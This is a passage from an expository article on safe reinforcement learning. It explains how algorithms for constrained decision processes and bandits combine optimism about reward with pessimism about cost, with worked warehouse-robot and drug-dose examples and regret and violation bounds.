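# Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost in safe reinforcement learning

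## Constraints, uncertainty and the two kinds of estimate

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. It searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. At the start the agent does not know how its environment responds, so it has to experiment, and some of the actions it tries may do damage.

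One family of methods handles this uncertainty by estimating reward optimistically and cost pessimistically. The agent evaluates each policy using the highest reward and the highest cost that are consistent with the data. The optimistic reward estimate encourages the agent to try unfamiliar behaviour, while the pessimistic cost estimate keeps it from behaviour that the data do not yet show to be safe.

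### The constrained problem

Most of this work uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Take a delivery robot in a warehouse. Each arrival earns it a reward of 1, and each collision adds a cost of 1. A working day is one episode of $T$ steps, and the dynamics $f$ determine, up to random noise, which state follows each state and action. A policy $\pi$ then has an expected total reward $J_r(\pi,f)$ and an expected total cost $J_c(\pi,f)$:

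$$J_r(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $f^*$ for the true dynamics and $d$ for the budget, the largest expected total cost allowed, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi,f^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^*)\le d.$$

The constraint limits the average number of collisions per day. With $d=0.1$, the robot may collide once in ten days on average, and a day with two collisions does not by itself violate the constraint. Since the expected number of collisions is never smaller than the probability of at least one, the same limit keeps the chance of a collision on any given day to at most 10%. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) interprets the constraint as a bound on the probability of reaching harmful states. If $d$ exceeds 1, this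 bound is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1, and the constraint limits only the average number of collisions.

A designer could instead subtract collisions from the reward. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prefer to keep reward and cost separate, because an agent with a single score can reach a high total through harmful behaviour. The separation helps only with harms that the cost function records.

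A budget can also make the best policy random. Suppose a busy corridor allows 10 deliveries a day at an expected 0.4 collisions, while a back road allows 4 deliveries with no collisions. With $d=0.1$, taking the corridor every day exceeds the budget, and taking the back road every day leaves it unused. The robot does best by choosing the corridor with probability 1/4 each day, for 5.5 expected deliveries and exactly 0.1 expected collisions. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, stress this need for randomness. Because of it, the backward, step-by-step calculation that solves ordinary decision processes may fail here, although linear programming still works when states and actions are few.

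For larger problems many algorithms fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that converts cost into lost reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[J_r(\pi,f)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi,f)-d)\big].$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, the inner minimum drives $\lambda$ up and the objective down without limit. If the policy stays strictly within the budget, the minimum is at $\lambda=0$ and the objective is just the reward. In practice, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ a little whenever the current policy's cost exceeds $d$ and lowers it, never below zero, when the cost is less than $d$. For the robot, the break-even weight is 15 deliveries per collision, since $10-15\times0.4=4$. The corridor scores higher at any lower weight and the back road at any higher one, so a simple update tends to swing between an unsafe policy and an overcautious one.

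### What more data can settle

On its first day, the robot does not have the corridor's figures of 10 and 0.4. Experience will remove only part of its uncertainty. Suppose people step out of a doorway in the corridor on 30% of the robot's passes. After three passes, the robot has almost no information about that frequency, but after a thousand, the standard error of its estimate is about 1.5 percentage points. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data is called epistemic uncertainty. The robot still cannot predict whether someone will step out on the next pass, and this remaining randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty.

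"Epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, and "aleatoric" from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model in use. A coin toss, for example, is random until someone knows the coin's physical state well enough to predict the result. A sensor that detected what was behind the door would likewise let the robot predict what had seemed random.

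Exploration takes time and sacrifices reward, and sometimes safety, in exchange for information, so it makes sense only where there is something to learn. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes the standard failure, in which an agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly can get stuck watching television static, where its prediction errors stay large and its model never improves. Likewise, after a thousand passes, the robot has little left to learn at the doorway and no reason to explore it further, even though it still cannot predict who will step out or when. This aleatoric uncertainty still matters for safety, but the expectation in $J_c$ already averages over it.

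The textbook claim that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with data holds only when the data are informative about what is unknown. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two locations and one hidden bit. Observations at the first location are fair coin flips that carry no information about the bit, while a single observation at the second reveals it. An agent that samples only the first location therefore knows no more about the second after a million observations than after none. This is a problem for safe exploration, because a cost constraint may forbid the agent from visiting the second location. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have given the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too many meanings, and proposes replacing it with an approach that starts from the decision at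 hand and its losses. The algorithms here don't need the full taxonomy, only an estimate of how wrong the model might be at each state and action.

### Plausible models and calibration

That estimate usually comes from a world model, which the agent learns and uses to simulate experience. The model predicts next states, and often rewards and costs. Usually more than one model is consistent with the data. These are the plausible models, and researchers represent them in two ways.

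A confidence set puts a band around a central prediction. After $n$ episodes the model supplies a mean $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an epistemic standard deviation $\sigma_n(s,a)$, and the set contains every function that stays inside the band:

$$\mathcal{F}_n=\{\tilde f:\;|\tilde f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{for all } s,a\}.$$

If the mean prediction for the robot's stopping distance is 0.5 metres, with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, then any average stopping distance from 0.3 to 0.7 metres is plausible. Individual stops also vary randomly around the average, and this range does not include that variation.

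A Bayesian posterior assigns probabilities to models instead of drawing a boundary around the plausible ones. The agent starts from a prior distribution over the model's parameters, updates it on the data, and draws a handful of models, each a complete account of how the warehouse might work. The largest cost among five draws is easy to compute, whereas finding the largest cost over all of $\mathcal{F}_n$ requires searching infinitely many functions and is generally intractable. However, five draws can easily miss a model in which the cost is high. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) treats the two forms together, since a posterior also yields a mean and a spread.

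Either way the guarantees rest on calibration. A model is calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie inside the band at every state and action and in every episode at once. This is far stronger than being right on most predictions. For Gaussian processes, statistical models whose standard deviation shrinks near past observations, there is a theorem. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state it with the width

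$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{nT}+1+\ln(d_x/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $d_x$ is the number of state coordinates, $\gamma_{nT}$ is the most information that $nT$ observations could carry about the dynamics, and $B$ bounds how far the true dynamics depart from the prior guess, in a norm that penalises irregular functions. Since $\gamma_{nT}$ grows with data, so does $\beta_n$, and the band narrows only where $\sigma_n$ falls faster than $\beta_n$ grows. The designer has to choose $B$ beforehand, and the theorem does not apply if the chosen value is too small.

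Neural networks have no such theorem. They are not calibrated in general, as Curi and colleagues acknowledge, though engineers can recalibrate them after training. A common substitute for $\sigma_n$ is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Young proves that in one training regime this disagreement falls to zero while real epistemic uncertainty persists, and that in another it reflects only how the networks were initialised. Such errors are more serious for cost than for reward, because too narrow a band on reward leaves a good route untried, while too narrow a band on cost can lead the agent to treat a dangerous route as safe.

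### Two upper bounds

Given a set $\mathcal{F}$ of plausible models, the whole principle fits in one line, which As and colleagues wrote down for LAMBDA, an agent that learns from images:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} J_r(\pi,f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal{F}} J_c(\pi,f')\le d.$$

Optimism means judging a policy by its most favourable plausible value, which is high for reward and low for cost, and pessimism means judging it by its least favourable one. Both inner maximisations produce upper bounds, so the formula is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. The models $f$ and $f'$ can differ, so the agent may judge a single policy by its reward in one imagined warehouse and its collisions in another.

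Some invented ranges show what the mixture does. Let $d=0.1$ again, and leave random mixtures of routes aside.

| Route | Plausible deliveries per day | Plausible collisions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8 to 12 | 0.05 to 0.7 |
| Loading bay | 3 to 9 | 0 to 0.08 |
| Back road | 4 | 0 |

If the robot is optimistic about both quantities, it enters the corridor, where 12 deliveries at 0.05 collisions look possible but the true cost is four times the budget. If it is pessimistic about both, it stays on the back road permanently because the loading bay might yield only 3 deliveries, and it never finds out whether that is true. The mixed rule excludes the corridor and picks the loading bay because it might yield 9. If the true figure is 3, the robot loses some deliveries while learning this but stays within the budget.

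The pessimistic safe set consists of the policies that satisfy the cost constraint under every plausible model. Expansion means collecting data that lower the worst-case costs of other policies, so that more of them enter the set.

Of the two estimates, the optimistic one is older. Curi and colleagues begin its history with Brafman and Tennenholtz's 2003 algorithm R-Max, which is optimistic about rewards. UCRL, an upper-confidence method that Jaksch and colleagues published in 2010, extends optimism to the dynamics by maximising over policies and plausible models together. An agent that acts on an optimistic estimate either earns the reward it expected or visits the place where its model is wrong and corrects it. Efroni and colleagues applied optimism to CMDPs with an algorithm that searches a set of plausible CMDPs for the most favourable one. The policy has to meet the constraint only in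 that CMDP, so its true cost can exceed the budget while the agent learns.

Pessimism about cost closes that gap. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues credit the combination of optimism about reward and pessimism about cost to earlier work on bandits, which are decision problems with a single step. But the combination can also make exploration difficult. Vignola and colleagues note that optimism may not be enough for good exploration under constraints, because the set of policies the agent is allowed to use can stop growing before it includes the best one.

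### Regret, violation and the timing of safety

Two running totals measure how a learner does over $K$ episodes. Regret is the reward it loses compared with the best safe policy $\pi^*$, and constraint violation is the expected cost it incurs in excess of the budget:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*,f^*)-J_r(\pi_k,f^*)\big),\qquad \text{Violation}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k,f^*)-d\big]_+ .$$

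The bracket $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Theorists look for totals that grow more slowly than $K$, so that the average per episode shrinks toward zero. The total typically grows like $\sqrt K$, which means that a hundred times as many episodes bring only ten times the total. Simple regret, by contrast, counts only the final policy.

The plus sign keeps days under the cost limit from offsetting days over it. If the robot repeatedly takes the corridor one day and the back road the next three, its expected costs of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 average exactly 0.1, so a plain signed sum shows no violation. The deliveries average 5.5, so it shows no regret either. With the plus sign, the violation grows by 0.3 every four days. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the signed version weak. They trace the problem to swings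 in multiplier-based algorithms, for which earlier proofs had covered only a random mixture of all the policies tried. Their algorithm damps the swings and achieves slow growth in the strong sense, for problems with finitely many states and actions.

Even the strong measure is limited, because the CMDP itself averages costs. A robot that chooses its route at random each morning, taking the corridor with probability one quarter, counts as safe every day, although in the long run it hits as many people as the robot with the four-day rota.

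Liu and colleagues distinguish two stricter targets. Zero violation means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent runs stays within the budget. Bounded violation means that the total excess never passes a constant, however long learning lasts. They sum the differences between cost and budget across episodes before taking the positive part, so a cautious episode can still offset a reckless one. Both results depend on slack, $d-c_0$, the budget minus the expected cost $c_0$ of a policy that stays strictly within it. For zero violation, the agent knows such a policy and its cost from the start; for bounded violation, it knows only that one exists and what it costs. The agent can run a new policy only if its worst-case cost estimate exceeds $c_0$ by no more than the slack. On the back road $c_0=0$ and the slack is 0.1, so the robot can vary its route as long as the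 variation adds at most 0.1 collisions under the worst plausible model. With no slack, any doubt about a new policy's cost would rule it out.

Safe reinforcement learning methods differ most in when they provide safety. Vignola and colleagues observe that many CMDP algorithms are safe only once they have converged. That is acceptable in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody and only the final policy is deployed. A robot that learns in the warehouse needs $J_c(\pi_n,f^*)\le d$ in every episode $n$, including the first. Wendl and colleagues accept lost reward during learning, but not lost safety. In 2022, As and colleagues still listed safety during learning as an open question for their method.

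No algorithm can meet that demand without assumptions about the dynamics, because nobody could certify its first policy. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume that at least one policy stays below the budget by some margin under every model that is plausible before learning begins. Such a starting point can come from recorded data, or from a simulator together with a bound on how far it departs from reality. If the real warehouse lies outside that bound, the robot may exceed its budget on the first day.

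## Safe bandits: why the asymmetry can work and what it costs

In each round of a bandit problem, the learner picks one of several actions, called arms, and observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost. Each round counts as a one-step episode, so $K$ is the number of rounds. The learner only has to find out the expected reward and cost of each arm, which makes bandits a good setting for checking whether optimism about reward still produces exploration when pessimism about cost limits which arms the learner may pick.

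### A learner that never studies the best action

Suppose the budget is an expected cost of 0.5 per round, and the learner may choose between actions at random. It knows two actions exactly and is uncertain about a third.

| Action | Reward | Cost | Error radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |
| B | 0.88 | 0.5 | none |
| C | 0.9 (estimate) | 0.5 (estimate) | 0.1 for each |

The error radius is half the width of the confidence band, so C's true cost may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Suppose also that the estimates for C are exactly right, though the learner cannot know this. The best safe policy is then to play C in every round, for a reward of 0.9.

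The pessimistic estimate of C's cost is 0.6, which exceeds the budget of 0.5, so the learner cannot play C every round. It can still play C in some rounds if it plays the low-cost action A in the others. Playing C with probability $p$ and A otherwise has a worst-case cost of $0.6p+0.1(1-p)$, which stays within the budget when $p\le 0.8$. Mixing C with B does not work because B alone uses the whole budget.

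Ordinary optimistic bandit algorithms add one error radius to the estimated reward. This raises the estimate for C to 1.0 and the estimate for the mixture to $0.8\times1.0+0.2\times0.3=0.86$. B is worth 0.88, so the learner plays B. Playing B yields no data about C, so the radius stays at 0.1 and the learner plays B in every later round. It loses 0.02 per round, so its regret grows in proportion to $K$. The learner never finds the best action, even though it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

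With an uncertainty bonus of 1.5 radii, the optimistic reward estimate is 1.05 for C and $0.8\times1.05+0.2\times0.3=0.90$ for the mixture. The learner now chooses the mixture over B and observes C in about four rounds out of five. As the band narrows, the worst-case cost of C falls toward 0.5 and the permitted share of C rises toward 100%.

### How large the bonus has to be

The figure of 1.5 comes from a short calculation. Let C cost exactly the budget $d$, let both its radii be $w$, and let A have reward $r_0$ and cost $c_0$. Pessimism assigns C a cost of $d+w$, so the largest permitted share of C is

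$$p=\frac{d-c_0}{d-c_0+w}.$$

If the bonus is $b$ radii, the mixture looks worth $p\,(r_C+b\,w)+(1-p)\,r_0$, where $r_C$ is the reward of C. Optimism works only if this value is at least $r_C$, the reward of the best safe policy. Otherwise a known action with a reward between the two can hold the learner's attention permanently, as B does. The bonus therefore has to make up for the reward that the learner gives up whenever it plays A, which means that $p\,b\,w\ge(1-p)(r_C-r_0)$. Since $(1-p)/p=w/(d-c_0)$, the radius cancels:

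$$b\;\ge\;\frac{r_C-r_0}{d-c_0}=\frac{0.9-0.3}{0.5-0.1}=1.5.$$

The numerator is the reward the learner sacrifices by playing A instead of C, and the denominator is the slack that A provides. The ratio is therefore the reward lost for each unit of cost that the learner must save, which is also what a Lagrange multiplier measures. In this example, any bonus above 1.25 radii would beat B, but if B's reward were 0.899, the learner would need almost the full 1.5.

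Below the threshold, uncertainty makes C less attractive. With a bonus of one radius, doubling both radii from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the apparent value of the mixture from 0.86 to 0.83, because the added caution about cost outweighs the added optimism about reward. With a bonus of two radii, the same change raises it from 0.94 to 0.97. One radius is enough in a bandit without a cost constraint, because there is no caution about cost to offset the optimism about reward.

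If A's cost is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the slack falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the threshold rises from 1.5 to 6. The learner may then play C only half the time, so C's estimated reward must be 1.5 for the mixture's to be 0.9. If rewards cannot exceed 1, no plausible model gives C a reward of 1.5. The bonus has to be this large to compensate for the rounds in which safety requires A. Capping the estimate at 1, which would seem harmless, would lower the mixture's estimated reward to 0.65 and send the learner back to B.

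These thresholds assume that the estimates are centred on the true values. A guarantee has to cover the case in which the reward estimate is one radius too low and the cost estimate one radius too high. The optimistic reward is then $b-1$ radii above the true reward and the pessimistic cost is two radii above the true cost, so the condition becomes $b\ge 1+2(r_C-r_0)/(d-c_0)$. The learner does not know $r_C$ either and has to replace it with the maximum reward of 1. The condition then requires at least 4.5 radii in the original example and at least 15 if A has a cost of 0.4.

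### When the uncertain action exceeds the budget

Suppose instead that C truly costs 0.6, at the top of its band, and the learner's estimates are the same as before. A learner that relies on the average estimate takes the cost to be 0.5, and one that is optimistic about cost takes it to be 0.4, so both play C in every round. They incur a cost of 0.6 per round, a fifth more than the budget, until they correct their estimates from the data. The pessimistic learner with a bonus of 1.5 radii plays its mixture, whose true cost is $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.1=0.5$, exactly the budget. As it plays, it learns what C costs. Once its estimate has reached, say, 0.58 with both radii at 0.05, it values the mixture at only 0.81 and goes back to B.

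This protection lowers the learner's reward at first. Whatever C's true cost, the first mixture actually earns $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78$ per round, 0.10 less than B. If C's true cost is 0.5, the mixture does not overtake B until the radius has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.014. Error radii typically shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so this takes roughly fifty times as much data on C as the learner had at the start. The eventual gain over B is 0.02 per round, so the learner makes up the lost reward only over a long run.

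### Exploring the safe set first

One response to the problem is to gather data about safety before trying to earn reward. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) develops this approach for linear bandits, in which each action is a list of numerical features and its expected loss is a weighted sum of them. The learner does not know the weights, but they are the same for every action, so observing the loss of one action helps it estimate the losses of others.

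Their safety constraint depends on the same unknown weights through a known matrix. The learner never observes how close it came to the limit, but every observed loss improves its estimate of the weights and therefore of the safe set. The constraint must hold for each action the learner takes, with high probability, so randomizing among actions does not help. The analysis assumes a known bound on the size of the weights and a convex set of actions that surrounds the zero action, so small enough actions in every direction are safe whatever the weights are.

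The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, starts by picking random actions from this small region. In each later round, it builds a confidence set for the weights, discards every action that would break the constraint under any plausible weights, and takes the remaining action with the lowest plausible loss. It uses the same confidence set to discard actions and to choose among the rest, without enlarging it on the reward side.

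Amani and colleagues call the extra loss from working inside a cautious safe set the "regret of safety". It depends on the distance between the cost of the best safe action and the limit, which they call the safety gap. If the gap is positive and the learner knows it, a first phase whose length grows logarithmically with $K$ is enough to certify the best action. Total regret is then of order $\sqrt K$ up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as for an unconstrained linear bandit.

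If the gap is zero or unknown, the first phase has to be much longer. After $K'$ rounds of random exploration, the error in the safe set is of order $1/\sqrt{K'}$, which adds regret of order $K/\sqrt{K'}$ over the remaining rounds. The exploration itself adds regret of order $K'$. The two are equal at $K'=K^{2/3}$, and Amani and colleagues prove a regret bound of that order, up to logarithms. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt K$ is 1,000 and $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000. A zero gap is common because it occurs whenever the best safe action uses the whole budget, as C does when it costs 0.5.

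In their simulations, leaving out Safe-LUCB's first phase led to much higher regret on one problem. They also tested a variant that estimates the gap as it runs and stops exploring once the estimate allows, but gave no separate regret analysis for it. They left open whether any algorithm could improve on $K^{2/3}$ when the gap is zero. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) later described a modified algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt K\log K$ for the same setting, so the slower rate seems to come from Safe-LUCB's method of exploration and not from the safety requirement.

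### Enlarging the bonus

A learner can avoid a separate phase if its bonus is large enough to keep it exploring. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* and described the use of different radii for reward and cost as their main innovation. Unlike in the setting of Amani and colleagues, reward and cost have separate unknown weights, and the learner observes both signals. Another difference is that the budget applies to the expected cost of the learner's random policy, which permits mixtures like that of A and C.

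Their algorithm for linear bandits, OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit), starts from one safe action with a known cost $c_0$ below the budget. In each round it estimates both sets of weights by regularised least squares and puts a confidence set around each. It then runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those certified as safe. Because $c_0$ is known exactly, the algorithm never has to estimate the safe action's cost and always has at least one policy to run.

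The proof generalises the calculation for A and C. If the best safe policy is among the certified ones, the chosen policy's optimistic reward is at least the best safe policy's true reward. If it is not, the proof mixes it with the safe action until the worst-case cost equals the budget. The learner may run this mixture, so the policy it chooses has at least as high an optimistic reward. The reward radius then only has to be large enough that the mixture's optimistic reward is at least the best safe policy's true reward. Pacchiano and colleagues leave the cost radius at its normal size and multiply the reward radius by $1+2/(d-c_0)$, which is 6 in the original example and 21 if A costs 0.4.

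Once this holds, the regret in each round is at most the difference between what the chosen policy promised and what it earns on average. The difference shrinks as data accumulate, but the enlarged radius multiplies all of it. With $m$ features, the regret is of order

$$\frac{m\sqrt K}{d-c_0},$$

again up to logarithmic factors. A fourfold reduction in slack therefore raises the bound about fourfold.

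The argument requires that an action with an uncertain cost also has an uncertain reward. This holds here because the radii for reward and cost come from the same observations, so the bonus is large exactly where pessimism is severe. If the learner knew the reward of C in advance and was uncertain only about its cost, a bonus proportional to reward uncertainty would be zero, however large its multiplier. The learner would value the mixture at 0.78 and play B forever. A designer who estimates the two uncertainties separately, or who has a precise model of reward and a poor one of cost, cannot rely on this proof.

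For a bandit with $N$ separate arms, the same paper gives a simpler algorithm, OPB. It adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and a margin to its average cost, then solves a linear program to find the best mixture of arms. The program always has a solution that uses at most two arms, so a typical mixture combines one cautious arm with one promising arm. The regret is of order $\sqrt{NK}/(d-c_0)$. In simulations with four arms and a safe arm of zero cost, OPB's regret rose as the budget fell, and its average cost stayed within the limit. The simulations illustrate the theorem on one small problem and do not show how loose the bound is.

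Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound, a level of regret that no algorithm can beat on every problem. Up to constants, it is the larger of $\sqrt{NK}$ and $1/(d-c_0)^2$, so some penalty for small slack is unavoidable. In long runs, however, $\sqrt{NK}$ is larger, and the lower bound no longer depends on slack. The two results leave open whether small slack must increase regret throughout learning or only add a fixed amount at the beginning.

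A later version, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, takes the reward of the safe action into account. The factor $1/(d-c_0)$ becomes

$$1+\frac{1-r_0}{d-c_0},$$

where 1 is the highest possible reward. This analysis requires the bonus of 4.5 or 15 radii from the worst-case calculation above. It shows that small slack matters less if the safe action is already good, since the learner then gives up little by playing it. A company whose current policy earns 95% of the maximum and leaves a slack of 0.05 has a factor of 2, while action A in its original form has 2.75. If the learner does not know $r_0$ and $c_0$, it can play the safe action for a while to estimate them, at a cost in regret that grows only logarithmically with $K$.

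The same correction carries over to problems with many steps, where Liu and colleagues use a reward bonus that grows with $1/(d-c_0)$. *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Shi and Li, 2021) takes a different approach to linear bandits. Its algorithm chooses actions much as an unconstrained optimistic algorithm does and handles the constraints through a separate dual update, which keeps computation low. Its regret also grows with $\sqrt K$ and with the inverse of a slack constant, but the algorithm guarantees zero violation only after an initial period whose length does not depend on $K$.

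### When every action has to be safe

Mixtures satisfy a budget on the average cost of a random choice. A stricter rule would require the expected cost of every action taken to stay within the budget. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that no learner can guarantee this with separate arms whose costs are unknown. Playing A reveals nothing about C, so the first trial of C might break the rule. The stricter rule becomes workable if the learner can move gradually from the safe action toward a new one and learn along the way. They require the set of actions to be star-convex around the safe action, meaning it contains the whole straight line from the safe action to any other. Drug doses are an example, since a doctor can give a patient a tenth of a dose before giving half.

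Even then the limit applies to an average, so a dose with an acceptable expected toxicity can still make a particular patient seriously ill. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) therefore places the limit on the cost that actually occurs. In each round the learner sees a patient's features $x$ and chooses a dose $a$ between 0 and 1. A known increasing function $g(a)$ multiplies the benefit, the toxicity and the random variation in both, so larger doses also have less predictable effects. The toxicity must stay below $d$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

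Their algorithm, High-Probability Constrained UCB, gives a dose only if

$$g(a)\,\Big[\hat c(x)+w(x)+\kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big]\le d.$$

Here $\hat c(x)$ is the estimated toxicity of a full dose for this patient, $w(x)$ is the error radius of the estimate, and $\kappa$ measures the size of the random variation. The uncertainty in $w(x)$ is epistemic, while the last term is aleatoric and would not appear in a constraint on expected cost.

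The last term can substantially reduce the expected benefit. Suppose the toxicity of a full dose has a known mean of 0.5, with $\kappa=0.2$ and $d=0.5$. An expected-cost rule permits the full dose, although with symmetric variation about half of the patients given it would exceed the limit. With $\delta=0.05$ the bracket comes to 0.99, and the realised-cost rule permits about half the effect of a full dose. The lost half of the expected benefit is never recovered, and it doesn't count as regret because Dragazis and Pacchiano compare their learner with an ideal one that obeys the same rule. The tolerance also applies to each round separately, so over 1,000 patients a 5% tolerance is consistent with 50 cases above the limit.

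The only safe action the learner needs to know in advance is the zero dose, which has no effect. From known bounds on the unknown weights and on the patient features, it can choose a small first dose that is safe in the required sense. The regret is of order $m\sqrt K$, with a factor that grows as $1/d$. Because the zero dose has zero cost, $d$ is also the slack.

This algorithm does not enlarge its reward bonus, since a small dose is just as informative as a large one. The learner can divide what it observes by $g(a)$ to recover the effect of a full dose, and the random variation is assumed to shrink along with the dose. Caution about toxicity therefore lowers the dose, but the learner still gets data, and there is no action like B that earns well and reveals nothing about the alternative. If part of the variation came from a measuring instrument and stayed the same at every dose, dividing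 by a small $g(a)$ would magnify it, and cautious doses would be much less informative.

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one that limits only expected cost, at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. Under their algorithm, the realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds at every budget. Under the expected-cost algorithm, it exceeded the limit in 23.9% of rounds at the lowest budget and 13.2% at the highest. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, since the expected-cost algorithm was not designed to control realised cost. But it does show how often a policy that is safe on average can exceed the limit in individual rounds.

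They also tested the algorithm on NASA records of lithium-ion batteries, with the current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated the fitted weights as the truth, so that they had a known right answer. The test therefore shows that the method works with 2,048 features, but not that it would stay safe if battery temperatures did not follow a linear model. They left a thorough clinical study to later work because large medical datasets with detailed patient information are hard to obtain.

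## Small decision processes: OptPess-LP and DOPE

In a problem with several steps, unlike in a bandit, an action also affects which state the agent reaches next, so the agent must learn these transitions too. When the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, it can estimate all of this by counting.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, used a test environment that is small enough to follow by hand. Three states, numbered 1 to 3, form a ring. At each of six steps, the agent either moves to the next state or stays where it is. Staying earns a reward equal to the number of the state and adds a cost of 1, while moving earns and costs nothing. The budget is $d=3$. An agent that starts in state 1 does best by moving twice, staying in state 3 for three steps and then moving on, which earns 9 at a cost of 3. (Bura and colleagues describe the state's number as a quantity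 to minimise, but then the best policy would be to move at every step and the constraint would never matter, so it presumably serves as a reward.)

### Errors that carry forward

Let $|S|$ be the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode, written $T$ earlier. Suppose the agent's estimate of each transition probability may be wrong by up to $\beta$. Each of the $|S|$ possible next states can lead to a further cost of up to $H$, so the errors at a single step change the expected total cost by at most $|S|H\beta$. In the ring this bound is $18\beta$, compared with $\beta$ for an equally large error in the immediate cost. The actual change is at most half the bound, because probabilities sum to one and an overestimate for one next state must be offset by underestimates for others.

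OptCMDP, the algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, is optimistic about both reward and cost. With $\mathcal{M}_k$ for the transition probabilities, rewards and costs that lie inside their error bands before episode $k$, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{(P',r',c')\in\mathcal{M}_k} J_{r'}(\pi,P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c'}(\pi,P')\le d.$$

The chosen policy's true cost can exceed the budget, but only by an amount on the order of the error bands along its path. These bands narrow roughly like $1/\sqrt k$ as the episode number $k$ rises, so the total violation and the regret over $K$ episodes both grow like $\sqrt K$. Bura and colleagues give both bounds as $H^2|S|\sqrt{|A|K}$ up to logarithms, while Liu and colleagues quote a version larger by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$. The largest violations are likely to come in early episodes, when the agent has the least data.

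C-UCRL, an earlier algorithm by Zheng and Ratliff, avoided violations altogether but, unlike OptPess-LP, required the transition probabilities in advance.

### OptPess-LP step by step

Liu and colleagues designed OptPess-LP for an agent that already has one strictly safe policy $\pi_0$ and knows its expected cost $c_0$. For each step, state and action, the agent keeps a count $N$ of its visits. It also records the average reward $\hat r$, the average cost $\hat c$ and the fraction of visits that led to each next state, which gives the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$. A single confidence radius applies to all of these estimates:

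$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{Z}{\max(N,1)}},\qquad Z=\ln\frac{16|S|^2|A|HK}{\delta}.$$

The logarithm makes the bands wide enough to hold for all states, actions, steps and episodes at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a run of a million episodes in the ring with $\delta=0.01$, $Z$ is about 26, so the radius is 5.1 before the first visit and 0.05 after 10,000 visits.

Before each episode, the agent raises every cost estimate to

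$$\bar c=\hat c+(1+|S|H)\,\beta.$$

One radius covers the error in the cost, and the other $|S|H$ radii cover the errors in the transitions. A policy's total inflated cost in the estimated model is then at least its true expected cost. The agent can therefore plan with the estimated model alone, without searching for the worst plausible transitions.

Any policy whose inflated cost is at most $d$ is safe to run. At first there may be no such policy, because even the inflated cost of $\pi_0$ can exceed the budget. The agent therefore runs $\pi_0$ as long as its inflated cost is at least $(d+c_0)/2$, halfway between its true cost and the budget. During this period the data do not yet certify $\pi_0$, so its safety rests entirely on prior knowledge. Once its inflated cost falls below the halfway mark, more than half of the slack $d-c_0$ is unused, so policies that occasionally depart from $\pi_0$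 can also have an inflated cost of at most $d$.

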